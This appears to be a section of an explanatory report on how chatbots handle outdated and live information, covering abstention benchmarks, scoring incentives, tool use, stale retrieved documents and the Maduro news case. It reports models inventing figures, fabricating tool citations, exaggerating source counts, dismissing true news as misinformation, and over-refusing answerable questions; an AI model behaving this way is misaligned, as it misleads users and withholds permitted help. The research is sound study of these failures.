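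A recalled price may be much older than the training cutoff, and the model may be unable to date it. In that case, the answer should either describe the figure only as dating from some time before the cutoff or leave it out.

*AbstentionBench* measures whether models warn people. Under its scoring instructions, accuracy does not matter for this purpose, so an invented price with a warning passes as easily as a real one.

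### How often models abstain

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some lack a necessary detail, some rest on a false assumption, and others concern something that changed after training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Llama 3.1 8B classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human ones for 88 percent of a sample of replies.

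The category closest to live questions, "stale", includes questions from FreshQA, the benchmark of changing facts. The researchers compared the FreshQA answers of 28 October 2024 with those of 18 December and treated a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed.

The paper's appendix gives a result for this category for only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. It abstained on 95 percent of the stale questions where it should have, compared with 53 percent of questions with a false premise. Kirichenko and colleagues describe performance on stale questions as saturated, meaning it has little room to improve.

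That figure is probably too high. On a smaller version of the benchmark, with 100 questions from each dataset, the same model abstained on only 74 percent of stale questions. Few of FreshQA's 600 answers can have changed in seven weeks, so the smaller sample may contain only a handful of stale questions. Llama 3.1 8B also judged its own replies, and its instructions included the benchmark's label for whether abstaining was appropriate.

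Even so, the result shows that a small model can learn to warn people about outdated information. Other models haven't learned this nearly as well. For example, gpt-oss-120b tried to answer most of the *LLMLagBench* news questions about events after its knowledge boundary.

Larger models did not abstain much more often. Across all categories, the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters abstained on 66 percent of the questions that called for it, compared with 64 percent for the 70 billion version and 68 percent for the 405 billion version.

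On FreshQA, models that answered more of the answerable questions correctly tended to abstain less on the unanswerable ones. This may be because a model that has learned more facts has an old answer available more often. That would fit Shah and colleagues' finding that models gave both more wrong and more correct revenue figures for large companies.

Reasoning training affected abstention much more than model size did. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length with the ordinary models they were built from. Over all categories, abstention fell from 66 to 46 percent in DeepSeek R1 Distill and from 71 to 43 percent in s1.1. The average drop was 24 percentage points, which the paper writes as 24%. Both reasoning models got slightly more of the answerable questions right.

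The models' reasoning often contained doubts that their final answers left out. When a question about a sliding ladder omitted the ladder's length, s1.1 noted this in its reasoning and tried several lengths, then chose one of the four answers anyway.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training on problems with checkable answers pushes models towards definite replies. But when they tested that training stage in the two Tülu 3 models, abstention fell by only one or two points. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 66 percent of questions, almost as often as GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, which abstained on 69 percent.

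Newer models still answer many questions they should decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave four leading models from 2025 the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts that do not change. The shares below are calculated from their published scores and may be off by a percentage point or two because of rounding.

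| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly but almost never abstained. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about half of the questions it didn't get right, and GPT-5 on about one in seven. The answers to these questions don't depend on the date, so the results are only indirect evidence about requests for live information. They do show that models newer than those in *AbstentionBench* still guess, and that how often they guess differs greatly between developers.

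### Why a guess beats silence

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation based on how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A student taking such an exam should never leave a question blank, and a model that developers select for high scores will tend to guess for the same reason.

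The calculation is short. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, then

expected score of answering = *p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only if

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

Guessing is worthwhile whenever the model has any chance of being right, if wrong answers carry no penalty. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

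The table compares three answers. The share price is a guess with a 5 percent chance of being close enough to count as right. The euro rate is six months old and, as calculated earlier, has a 62 percent chance of being within 5 percent of today's rate. The settled fact has a 99 percent chance of being right.

| Penalty *L* | Answer only above | Share price (5%) | Euro rate (62%) | Settled fact (99%) |
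|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.05 | +0.62 | +0.99 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.90 | +0.24 | +0.98 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.80 | −0.52 | +0.96 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.50 | −2.80 | +0.90 |

If a guess at the share price has a 5% chance of being right, its expected score reaches zero when the penalty for a wrong answer is *L* = 0.05/0.95, or one nineteenth of a point. A test that deducted even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would therefore make it better to abstain than to guess. But in a survey of ten popular benchmarks, Kalai and colleagues found nine that gave no credit for "I don't know" and one, WildBench, that gave partial credit.

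The choice of penalty also changes how the models rank. By accuracy alone, Claude Opus 4.5 comes last of the four models on SimpleQA. With a penalty of 1, it moves up to second place, behind Gemini 3 Pro, because it gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 or Grok 4.

OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that tests contribute to invented answers indirectly, through developers who use test scores to choose data, training methods and the model they release. Pre-training also creates a tendency to state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a pre-trained model's error rate on arbitrary facts such as birthdays should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. That data cannot include a price set after training.

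Their remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes. In the 2026 study, the four models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, which is worse than a model would have scored by declining every question.

The same study tested a simple safeguard. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28 to 9 percent but also cut right answers from 71 to 61 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, versions with the safeguard scored higher for every model and every penalty.

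This safeguard should catch many invented prices, because they tend to vary between attempts. It would catch few outdated ones, because a model that has learned an old price well will probably give it both times.

In everyday use, nobody states the penalty for a wrong answer. The question "What is Amazon trading at?" could come from someone curious or someone about to sell, and a wrong answer costs the seller much more. The calculation also leaves out the option of giving an older price with its date. A model may have very low confidence in today's price but high confidence that the price was about $152 in May. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model should give the most useful reply that meets the required level of confidence, which for many live questions would be the older figure with its date.

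### Other explanations

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes that a model chooses between answering and abstaining. It argues that a language model only ever calculates the next token, so rewards can change the style of its text but the model must still produce text. That description of the process is right, but "I can't see live prices" is also a series of tokens. The incentive account only requires that training can make that sentence more likely, which it can.

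Experiments with different rewards support this reply. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward that was as high for an honest expression of uncertainty as for a correct answer. The model had rarely abstained before. Afterwards, it abstained on 55 percent of the questions in PopQA, a test of general facts, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22 to 40 percent.

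By these figures, wrong answers fell from roughly three quarters of all PopQA questions to about 27 percent. The share of correct answers also fell, by less than 15 percent in relative terms. The model therefore mostly abstained on questions it would otherwise have gotten wrong.

A model rewarded only for saying "I don't know" could get the top score by never answering a question, so the size of that reward has to be chosen carefully. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested different sizes. Moderate rewards considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

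These experiments show that rewards can change how often a model abstains, but not how much of the guessing in commercial chatbots comes from test scores. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to recall a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but don't test them separately. The study tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model can recall almost nothing in either case, but the honest reply differs.

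Human ratings of replies during post-training may be another cause. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A rater who doesn't check the share price may well prefer "$152.40" to "I can't see today's price". Both these ratings and test scores could affect the same model.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives a third explanation alongside these two, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid such errors on every possible input. If so, developers can reduce errors but never eliminate them. The proof covers all possible questions together, so it doesn't imply that a model must invent answers to an easily recognised type of question, such as those about today's share price.

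### Can a model tell that it needs outside data?

A model can't abstain at the right times if it can't tell questions that need current information from those that don't. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, looked for this distinction in four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They used questions that need outside information, such as "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?", and questions that don't, such as "Which chemical element has the symbol Fe?"

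Choo and colleagues recorded the models' hidden states, the numbers that each layer calculates, at the last token of the prompt, before the models replied. They then used 1,600 labelled questions to train a probe, a simple formula that weights these numbers and outputs a yes or no. They also showed the models four examples and asked them to label the questions in words.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe correctly classified whether a question needed outside information 97.3 percent of the time, compared with 78.8 percent for the model's own labels. On the 920 test questions, that is about 25 errors for the probe and 195 for the model. The probes and models also labeled whether a question required calculation and whether it asked for an action, such as a booking. Across the four models, the probes got all three labels right for 92.5 to 94.8 percent of questions, while the models did so for 54.4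 to 69.5 percent.

Some of the probes' success comes from obvious clues in the wording. Simple programs that used only the questions' text got all three labels right 83 to 86 percent of the time. Choo and colleagues therefore wrote misleading questions, such as one about a report titled "Current Stock" that already gave the number of cables it asked for. On the 77 misleading questions about outside information, the Llama probe's accuracy fell to 73 percent, compared with 56 to 65 percent for the text-only programs. This suggests that the hidden states contain more than keywords, though the probe's advantage is modest.

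The comparison between probe and model is also uneven, because the probe learned from 1,600 examples and the model had four. With more examples or a different prompt, the model might label the questions much better. The researchers did not test whether the model uses this information when it replies. They could change the relevant numbers and check whether the model then abstains more often, much as van Adrichem and colleagues did with verb tense.

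The probe also detects only what kind of question the model has received, not whether that model has learned the answer. That is enough for a share price, which always needs outside data, but not for a tax threshold that may have changed.

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 larger models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4, on 1,076 tasks. Of the tasks, 310 required outside tools, such as a source of real-time data, and 398 were tasks a model can do alone, such as translation. The other 368 combined both, such as a question about the capital of France and today's weather there. The researchers first asked each model which tools a task required, without letting it carry out the task. In a separate test, the models were free to carry out the tasks.

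Every model scored between 96.6 and 99.4 percent at naming the tools a task required. The results were very different when no tool was needed, as these examples show.

| Model | Named the right tools when necessary | Named no tool when none was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 98% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 99% | 33% |
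| GPT-4o | 99% | 24% |
| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | 99% | 8% |

The Qwen model scored 99 percent on the tasks that required tools, but it also asked for tools on 92 percent of the tasks that required none. Its high score is therefore poor evidence that it can recognise a live question. GPT-5 is the only model in the table that did well on both kinds of task. However, Li and colleagues used GPT-5 to produce the reference solutions and warn that this may have biased its results.

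Scores for naming the right tools fell to between 51 and 86 percent on the mixed tasks. Mixed questions are common in ordinary conversation, where someone may ask about a company's history and its share price in the same message.

Models that can name the right tool also don't always use it. When the models worked freely on tasks that required tools, they scored from 56 to 97 percent. For nearly all of them, the more common mismatch was naming the right tools but failing to use them correctly. If a model behaves the same way when it has no tools, it may correctly identify that a question needs live information and still answer from memory.

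### When models warn too much

A developer could prevent nearly every unsupported figure by training a chatbot to decline whenever it has any doubt, but this would also block correct answers. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) instructed GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two models from 2024, to abstain when they lacked evidence. In a 50-question test, the models stopped giving unsupported answers but also declined 10 percent of the questions they could have answered.

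Unnecessary warnings make the necessary ones less useful. Suppose people ask a chatbot 1,000 questions, 100 of which need live information. If it adds a warning to 95 percent of its answers to those questions and 10 percent of its other answers, it gives 95 useful warnings and 90 about facts that haven't changed, so nearly half its warnings are needless. People who check a few of the needless ones and find nothing wrong may start to ignore all warnings, including those on live figures such as share prices.

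Most models in *AbstentionBench* rarely abstained from questions they should have answered. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception in the stale category, where Tülu 3 post-training made unnecessary abstention more common. Some of that caution may have been reasonable. The benchmark treats a question as answerable if its answer stayed the same between October and December 2024, but a model whose training data ended earlier couldn't know which answers had changed. Such a model would be justified in warning that a head of government might have left office, even if the leader hadn't changed.

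The same caution makes no sense when a model is asked what year the Berlin Wall fell. In the scoring example, a model with a 99 percent chance of being right gives up an average of 0.90 to 0.99 points by abstaining, depending on the penalty. Abstaining would be better only if a wrong answer did more than 99 times as much harm as a right answer did good.

How much warning a reply needs should therefore depend on how fast the fact changes. Six months after the cutoff, a fact that changes every four years on average has an 88 percent chance of still being right, which is enough to justify a plain answer at a penalty of 3 but not at 9. A fact that changes yearly, such as a tax threshold, has a 61 percent chance, so it needs a caveat even at a penalty of 3.

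For facts that change every year or every few years, giving an as-of date is usually better than refusing to answer. "The threshold was £12,570 as of May 2026" is only a few words longer than the figure alone. Readers can use it immediately if they know of no change since May, or check it if they have heard about a new budget.

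## Do web search and data feeds solve the problem?

Search and data feeds can supply facts that the model lacks. In the price test by Rajpurohit and colleagues, the errors disappeared when the researchers put live quotes into the prompt. But an assistant with its own tools has to call them when needed, find a source that is still current and use what it finds, and it can fail at any of these steps.

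### From the question to the answer

Suppose that on Saturday, 5 December 2026, someone asks an assistant with web search what a euro is worth in dollars. The assistant first decides whether to answer from memory or search. If it searches, the model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the software adds their text to the conversation. The model then uses that text to write an answer. Engineers call this process retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

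| Step | What can go wrong with time |
|---|---|
| Search decision | The assistant treats a live question as a settled one and gives the rate from its training data. |
| Query | The model assumes the wrong year and searches for "euro dollar rate 2025". |
| Retrieved page | The search engine returns an old article, or an old copy of a page that has since changed. |
| Reading | The model overlooks the date on the page, or prefers the rate it remembers. |
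| Answer | The model leaves out the as-of date, so Friday's closing rate reads like a rate from this minute. |

A chatbot could realistically put the wrong year in a search query, since Google's AI Overviews still gave the year as 2024 in May 2025. Even if each of the five steps went right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would go right only about 77 percent of the time. This may partly explain why a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found outdated answers even from assistants that can search.

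### When an assistant decides to search

Searching costs money and slows down the reply, so most assistants don't search for every question. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), automated routing systems trigger searches based on signals from the question and its context. The companies do not disclose how this routing works, and it probably changes often.

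A simple rule shows how often an assistant ought to search. Let *q* be the chance that the remembered answer is still right, *H* the harm a wrong answer does and *c* the cost of a search. If a search always finds the right answer, it is worthwhile when

(1 − *q*) × *H* > *c*

If a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as having to run a search, the assistant should search whenever its answer has more than a 2 percent chance of being out of date. By the rough formula for how facts age, a fact that changes every four years on average passes that threshold about a month after the training cutoff, and one that changes yearly passes it after about a week. The leading models of December 2026 are at least five months past their cutoffs, so they should look up nearly everything that changes at all. If a wrong answer were only ten times as bad as a search, the assistant wouldn't need to look up the four-year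 fact until about five months after the cutoff.

The assistant has to estimate *q* before it searches. A model that estimates *q* from its weights may badly misjudge a surprising event, because everything it learned in training suggests that the event did not happen. It may then be most confident, and least likely to search, on exactly the questions where its memory is wrong.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

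On 3 January 2026, United States forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. A few hours later, shortly before 9 a.m. in New York, the magazine WIRED asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as most people do. Perplexity, a search service built around a chatbot, advertised real-time answers to any question.

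Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the two wrong answers. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and stated that Maduro was still in power. It attributed the user's supposed confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also rejected the premise, said Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025", and suggested that claims to the contrary came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

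Claude searched the web and corrected itself, and Gemini also got the news right. The correct information was therefore available to chatbots that morning.

In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus writes that he tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after its wrong answer and found that OpenAI had apparently already fixed the problem. A reader commenting on Slashdot that afternoon reported up-to-date answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. On 5 January the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University put WIRED's question to ChatGPT again, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly.

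The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a training cutoff of September 2024, and OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained it within two days. The Tow Center concluded in CJR that the cutoff could not be the cause, because a model limited by its cutoff would have given the outdated answer both times. The Tow Center instead blamed ChatGPT's inconsistent use of web search.

That is the most likely explanation for ChatGPT's error, but the evidence isn't conclusive. WIRED published only one conversation with each chatbot, and the Tow Center's test came after the fix that Marcus suspected. If OpenAI did intervene on 3 January, the later answer shows only that the fix worked. ChatGPT may instead have searched that morning and failed to find or use the right pages. Repeating the question many times within the same hour would have shown whether ChatGPT searched only some of the time, and OpenAI's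 logs would show whether it searched in this case.

Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer gave WIRED a different explanation, saying the service had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that Perplexity used less computing power on the question and so may have answered from old data. The phrase "as of late 2025" fits that reading because it suggests information only weeks or months old, which could have come from an earlier search result. However, a date in the system prompt could also have led the model to write it.

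### Expected behaviour or a product defect?

WIRED described the wrong answers as "expected behavior" for chatbots whose training data stops at a cutoff, and reminded readers that chatbots are likely to be out of date. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, gave WIRED a similar explanation. In this view, a language model cannot take in the day's news by itself, and companies add search and manual corrections with mixed results, so people should not rely on chatbots for breaking news.

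The Tow Center objected that this puts the burden on users, who can't see the signals that determine whether a question triggers a search. It pointed to OpenAI's marketing statement that "ChatGPT will choose to search the Web based on what you ask" and Perplexity's promise of content sourced from the web in real time. CJR argues that if a company sells live search as the feature that keeps answers current, failing to use it on a plain question about current events is a product defect.

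Marcus is right about the model, which had no record of the raid in its weights, but the Tow Center is judging the product, which also includes the search tool and the software that decides when to use it. "Defect" is the better description of what users encountered, because they use the product and two competing products got the answer right at the same hour. Wrong routing can be a defect even if it is, as CJR itself says, an inherent problem of such systems.

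In its advertising, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would choose when to search, and the model could choose wrongly. Perplexity's claim was stronger because it promised live content without that qualification.

Better search decisions would fix only part of the problem. Even without a search, ChatGPT could have replied that it had no record of the raid and that its information might be out of date. Instead it told users that they had fallen for misinformation, which might make someone distrust the accurate news reports they had just read. Developers can work on that fault in post-training, whatever they do about search.

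### Looking again after time has passed

An assistant may search correctly and then rely on the result for too long. If it looked up a share price at 10 a.m. and the user asks again at 3 p.m., the old price is still in the conversation, and the assistant has to decide whether to look again.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this decision with 1,864 conversations covering 76 situations. In each conversation, the assistant used a tool, and the user later asked something that the earlier result might still answer. GPT-4o wrote the conversations from the researchers' examples, and the researchers checked them by hand. They made three versions of each, differing only in how long the user waited before the last question. The table gives the average waits.

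| How fast the information changes | Short wait | Medium wait | Long wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly, such as tax brackets | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderately, such as film showtimes | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Fast, such as live sports scores | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged whether the assistant should use the tool again or answer directly. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement and compared the decisions of 18 models from 2024 and 2025 with the human ones. Their score is the average of two percentages:

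score = ½ × (share looked up when people wanted a lookup + share answered directly when people wanted a direct answer)

A model that always looks things up scores 100 percent on one half of the test and zero on the other, so it averages 50 percent, the same as guessing. Without timestamps on the messages, the best model scored just over 55 percent, which is unsurprising because nothing in the conversation showed how much time had passed.

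With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65 percent. A model could score 65 percent by looking again in 80 percent of the cases where it should and in half the cases where it shouldn't. Most models used tools more often when given timestamps, but they did so in both kinds of case. Stating the elapsed time outright, as in "2 minutes passed", raised the score by at most a few points.

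The models seemed to use the length of the conversation as a partial signal of how old information was, since they used tools more often in longer conversations even when about the same amount of time had passed. Reasoning barely helped. In the written reasoning of six Qwen3 models, timestamps appeared in less than 4 percent of cases, and words about time in at most 16 percent.

Cheng and colleagues also tried to correct the behaviour. Adding a line to the system prompt reminding the model to be aware of the time elapsed had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples clearly helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini but did little for most others. Training worked much better. Five small models trained on the human preferences for 50 of the situations all improved greatly on the other 26.

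The standard here is people's preference, which is not always correct. For example, a share price can move within three seconds, even if nobody would bother to check it again that soon. The models are also at least a year old, and the success of such modest training suggests that newer ones could do much better if their developers worked on it. Developers can avoid the decision of whether to check again by having the software delete old results.

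### Skipped tools and ignored results

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) examines what happens when a model has a suitable tool and clear instructions to use it. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool to find a value, such as a share price. The other 250 call for general explanations that need no tool.

The tools in this test return made-up values that probably differ from those in the model's training data. For example, a price tool might return $247.83 for a share that the training data puts at about $180. An answer of $247.83 then shows that the model used the tool's result, while an answer near $180 suggests that it relied on its training data. A fixed set of rules and two language models sort each reply into a category by majority vote.

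The table shows seven of the 19 models in the main comparison. The first four columns of figures cover the 750 tasks that needed a tool, and the last covers the 250 that did not.

| Model | Used the result properly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented details | Used a tool needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86% | 12% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 16% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
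| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79% | 14% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76% | 17% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 29% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63% | 24% | 11% | 2% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 21% | 30% | 2% | 98% |

On the tasks that needed a tool, the most common failure in every model except Llama 3.1 8B was not using it. Even the best model, Grok-4.3, skipped the tool on about 88 of the 750 tasks. This happened even though the finance instructions, for example, stated that the model's training data was months or years out of date and prohibited replacing a tool's value with a remembered one. An assistant with looser instructions might do worse.

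Some of the recorded skips may have been calls to the wrong tool. Each field had nine tools, and one of the judging models was instructed to count a call to the wrong one as a skip. This could help explain why Llama 3.1 8B appears to have skipped the tool on a fifth of the tasks that needed one, while using tools on nearly all the tasks that didn't.

Models ignored the tool's result most often in finance. By the fixed rules alone, the typical model did so in 12.2 percent of finance tasks, compared with 0.7 percent in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models have plausible share prices and market values in memory, which compete with the ones the tool returns. The rules and the judging models also agreed least often in finance, so part of the difference may come from the scoring.

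In two further runs, with the small models GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, the software recorded no successful tool calls, though a technical fault may have blocked some of Mistral-7B's. Yet several answers began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by a plausible value. For the user, this is the worst kind of invented figure because it comes with a false source. An assistant could prevent this by having the software add source labels only for calls that took place.

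*ToolFailBench* includes none of the leading models of December 2026, and several of its models are small or old. Its made-up values are also a harsh test, since a careful person might question a price far from the one they remember. But real prices change that much, and a model that rejects surprising values will reject a correct price after a crash.

### When the page itself is out of date

Models can also rely too heavily on a retrieved page. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which official guidance reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the rules of online platforms. In one well-known legal reversal, the US Supreme Court in 2024 ended the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades.

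The researchers first asked each model the question without any document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with a short extract giving the old guidance, and counted how often the right answer became wrong. The table shows their closest comparison, with answer counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Model family | Right without a document | Wrong after an outdated extract | Wrong when also told to follow it |
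|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 53 | 16 (30%) | 35 (66%) |
| Qwen | 51 | 19 (37%) | 38 (75%) |

The extract gave the year of the old guidance, so the models had a clue that it might be out of date. They did much worse when told to follow the document. Developers have good reason to give that instruction, which is meant to prevent the errors in *ToolFailBench*, where models answered from memory instead of using correct results. With up-to-date documents, the models followed the guidance in 97 to 100 percent of trials.

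Larger models were not reliably safer. When told to follow the document, four open models with 7 to 72 billion weights lost between 17 and 91 percent of their right answers, depending on the model and the subject. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, lost 74 of 83 right answers on medical questions. Ahmed and colleagues report that figure alongside the results for models told to follow the document, so GPT-5.5 might well have lost fewer with a neutral prompt.

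The main experiments used a single short extract, which makes the old guidance more persuasive than it would be in an ordinary web search, where other pages may contradict it. But the models in these experiments already had the right answer in memory. A model asked for today's exchange rate has no correct figure to compare with an outdated page's, so it may be even more likely to repeat the outdated one.

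To test whether models understand dates, the researchers gave four open models the same old document with two different dates of use, one before its guidance lapsed and one after. Across 50 reversals of guidance, changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. The models did much better when the prompt also gave the date the guidance stopped applying. Qwen2.5 72B then switched from the old answer to the new one in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 cases when the prompt gave the end date in a sentence and in all 50 when it gave it in a small table. Models with seven or eight billion parameters improved less.

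Phan and Nguyen found something similar with questions about Vietnam's provinces, where including "as of" in the question worked better than putting a date in the system prompt. In both studies, models did better when the text stated which period mattered than when they had to work it out from a date.

Search software can help by ranking newer pages higher. Ahmed and colleagues tried this on sets of one current and two outdated documents. When the dates were accurate, the share of answers that became wrong fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The method helped little when the documents had no dates, and it could favour the outdated ones when the dates were wrong. Many web pages show the date of their last edit, which may have been minor.

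### Safeguards in working systems

One safeguard is to require the model to look up live information. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes a free assistant for programming and general tasks whose system prompt requires it to use its tools for news, weather, share prices, sports scores and other time-sensitive matters, and forbids answering from memory. Sen added the rule after the assistant reported news from the wrong year. Another rule bans exaggerated source counts, because the assistant had claimed to draw on more than 30 sources after visiting four web addresses.

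Sen gives no figures on how well these rules work, but the results for other rules in the same prompt are a reason for caution. One rule told the assistant to read a certain project file before doing anything else, and in 92 percent of 91 real tasks it never did. A stricter wording raised compliance to 100 percent in tests, but an earlier wording had also improved test results and then failed in real use.

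Sen also removed a feature that saved notes about a project between sessions. The notes went out of date as the program's code changed, but the software kept adding them to every new task. In several cases, this led the assistant to bring back already fixed bugs. Chatbots that save notes about their users could have the same problem, for example by recommending restaurants in a city the user has left.

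FinVeriQA, the financial assistant built by Rajpurohit and colleagues, enforces more of its safeguards in ordinary program code. A small model called Laya assigns each question to one of five routes, such as live prices or company figures. For a price question, a program fetches the quote from the data service Finnhub and stores it with its source and an expiry time of 60 seconds, after which the system has to fetch a new one. Mistral-7B writes the answer from the stored data.

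A one-minute expiry is short enough for most purposes. For a share with an annual volatility of 40 percent, the typical move during one minute of trading is about 0.13 percent, or 20 cents on a price of $152. Over a full trading day it is about 2.5 percent. The expiry does not account for delays before the quote reaches the system. If a feed runs 15 minutes late, a quote can be 16 minutes old before it expires, with a typical move of about 0.5 percent. A quote fetched on a Saturday gives Friday's closing price, so the answer still needs to include the time of the last trade.

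FinVeriQA can also let other AI programs request quotes. If a request fails, FinVeriQA returns an error message instead of sample data, so it doesn't present a placeholder as a live price. The program that receives the error still has to tell the user that no price is available.

The expiry time and the error message help only if the router sends the question to the right route. When the researchers tested Mistral-7B as the router, it sent "What is AMD's stock price right now?" to the route for company figures, with a stated probability of 97 percent. Laya sent all ten questions in the price test to the live route, though its average confidence was only 68 percent, so a developer who trusted the more confident model would have chosen the wrong one.

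### Correct numbers about the wrong company

On 6 November 2026, Rajpurohit and colleagues asked FinVeriQA how Nvidia's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter. Laya routed the question correctly, but the part of the program that supplies company figures was unfinished and still read from a sample file about AMD, another chip maker. Mistral-7B's answer used the AMD sample figures to state that Nvidia's revenue had risen by 7.6 percent to $7.10 billion, and it omitted margins.

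The answer passed FinVeriQA's automatic check on the first attempt. The check confirms that every number in the answer appears in the system's calculated notes and that every cited note or passage exists, but it does not compare the company in the notes with the company in the question. Only the accompanying chart was labeled "sample data".

The period was also wrong. The notes labelled the figures as the second quarter of the 2025 financial year. AMD's financial year follows the calendar, so the "last quarter" in the answer had ended more than a year earlier. Checking the dates would have caught the mistake even without checking the company names.

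The system therefore refuses to substitute sample data when a price quote fails, but it used sample data for revenue without a clear warning. It also used AMD's sample data to answer a second question, about the outlook in Alphabet's annual report, partly because it reused material saved from the Nvidia question. Unlike live prices, that saved material had no 60-second limit.

The researchers then tested more generally what happens when a model and its checker rely on the same faulty source. They took 60 questions about company reports and changed the key figure in each source passage by roughly a fifth to a quarter. Mistral-7B answered each question five times, and its most common answer was never the true figure. Yet its five answers agreed with each other slightly more often than when it was given the correct passages. Answering twice and comparing the results, the safeguard that worked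 for Kalai and colleagues, would not help here because every attempt starts from the same wrong number.

Checking the answers against the altered passage flagged 35 percent of them, compared with 77 percent when they were checked against the original. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-8B, tested on 40 questions, the figures were 68 and 90 percent. The higher figures are best-case results for an independent check, because the researchers already had the correct passage and a working system would first have to find it.

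To check a share price independently, the program could query a second data service and compare the company, the time and the value. If both services bought their quotes from the same supplier, they would share its errors. Small differences are normal when prices move every second, so the program would need a limit, perhaps 1 percent for an actively traded share. If the difference exceeded that limit, the program would give no price and tell the user that its sources differ.

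## What harm do outdated answers do?

When people ask a chatbot about the news, an election, a tax rule or a medical treatment, there is usually no automatic check to withhold a doubtful answer before they act on it, as a program that compares two price feeds can withhold a doubtful quote. Researchers have tested chatbots in all four areas and have good figures on how often the answers are wrong. There is less evidence on how many of the wrong answers are outdated, and very little on what happened to people who relied on one.

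### News

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest tests of chatbots' answers to news questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025, and journalists rated the replies. The project covered just over 3,000 questions, but the main figures come from 2,709 replies to a shared set of 30 questions.

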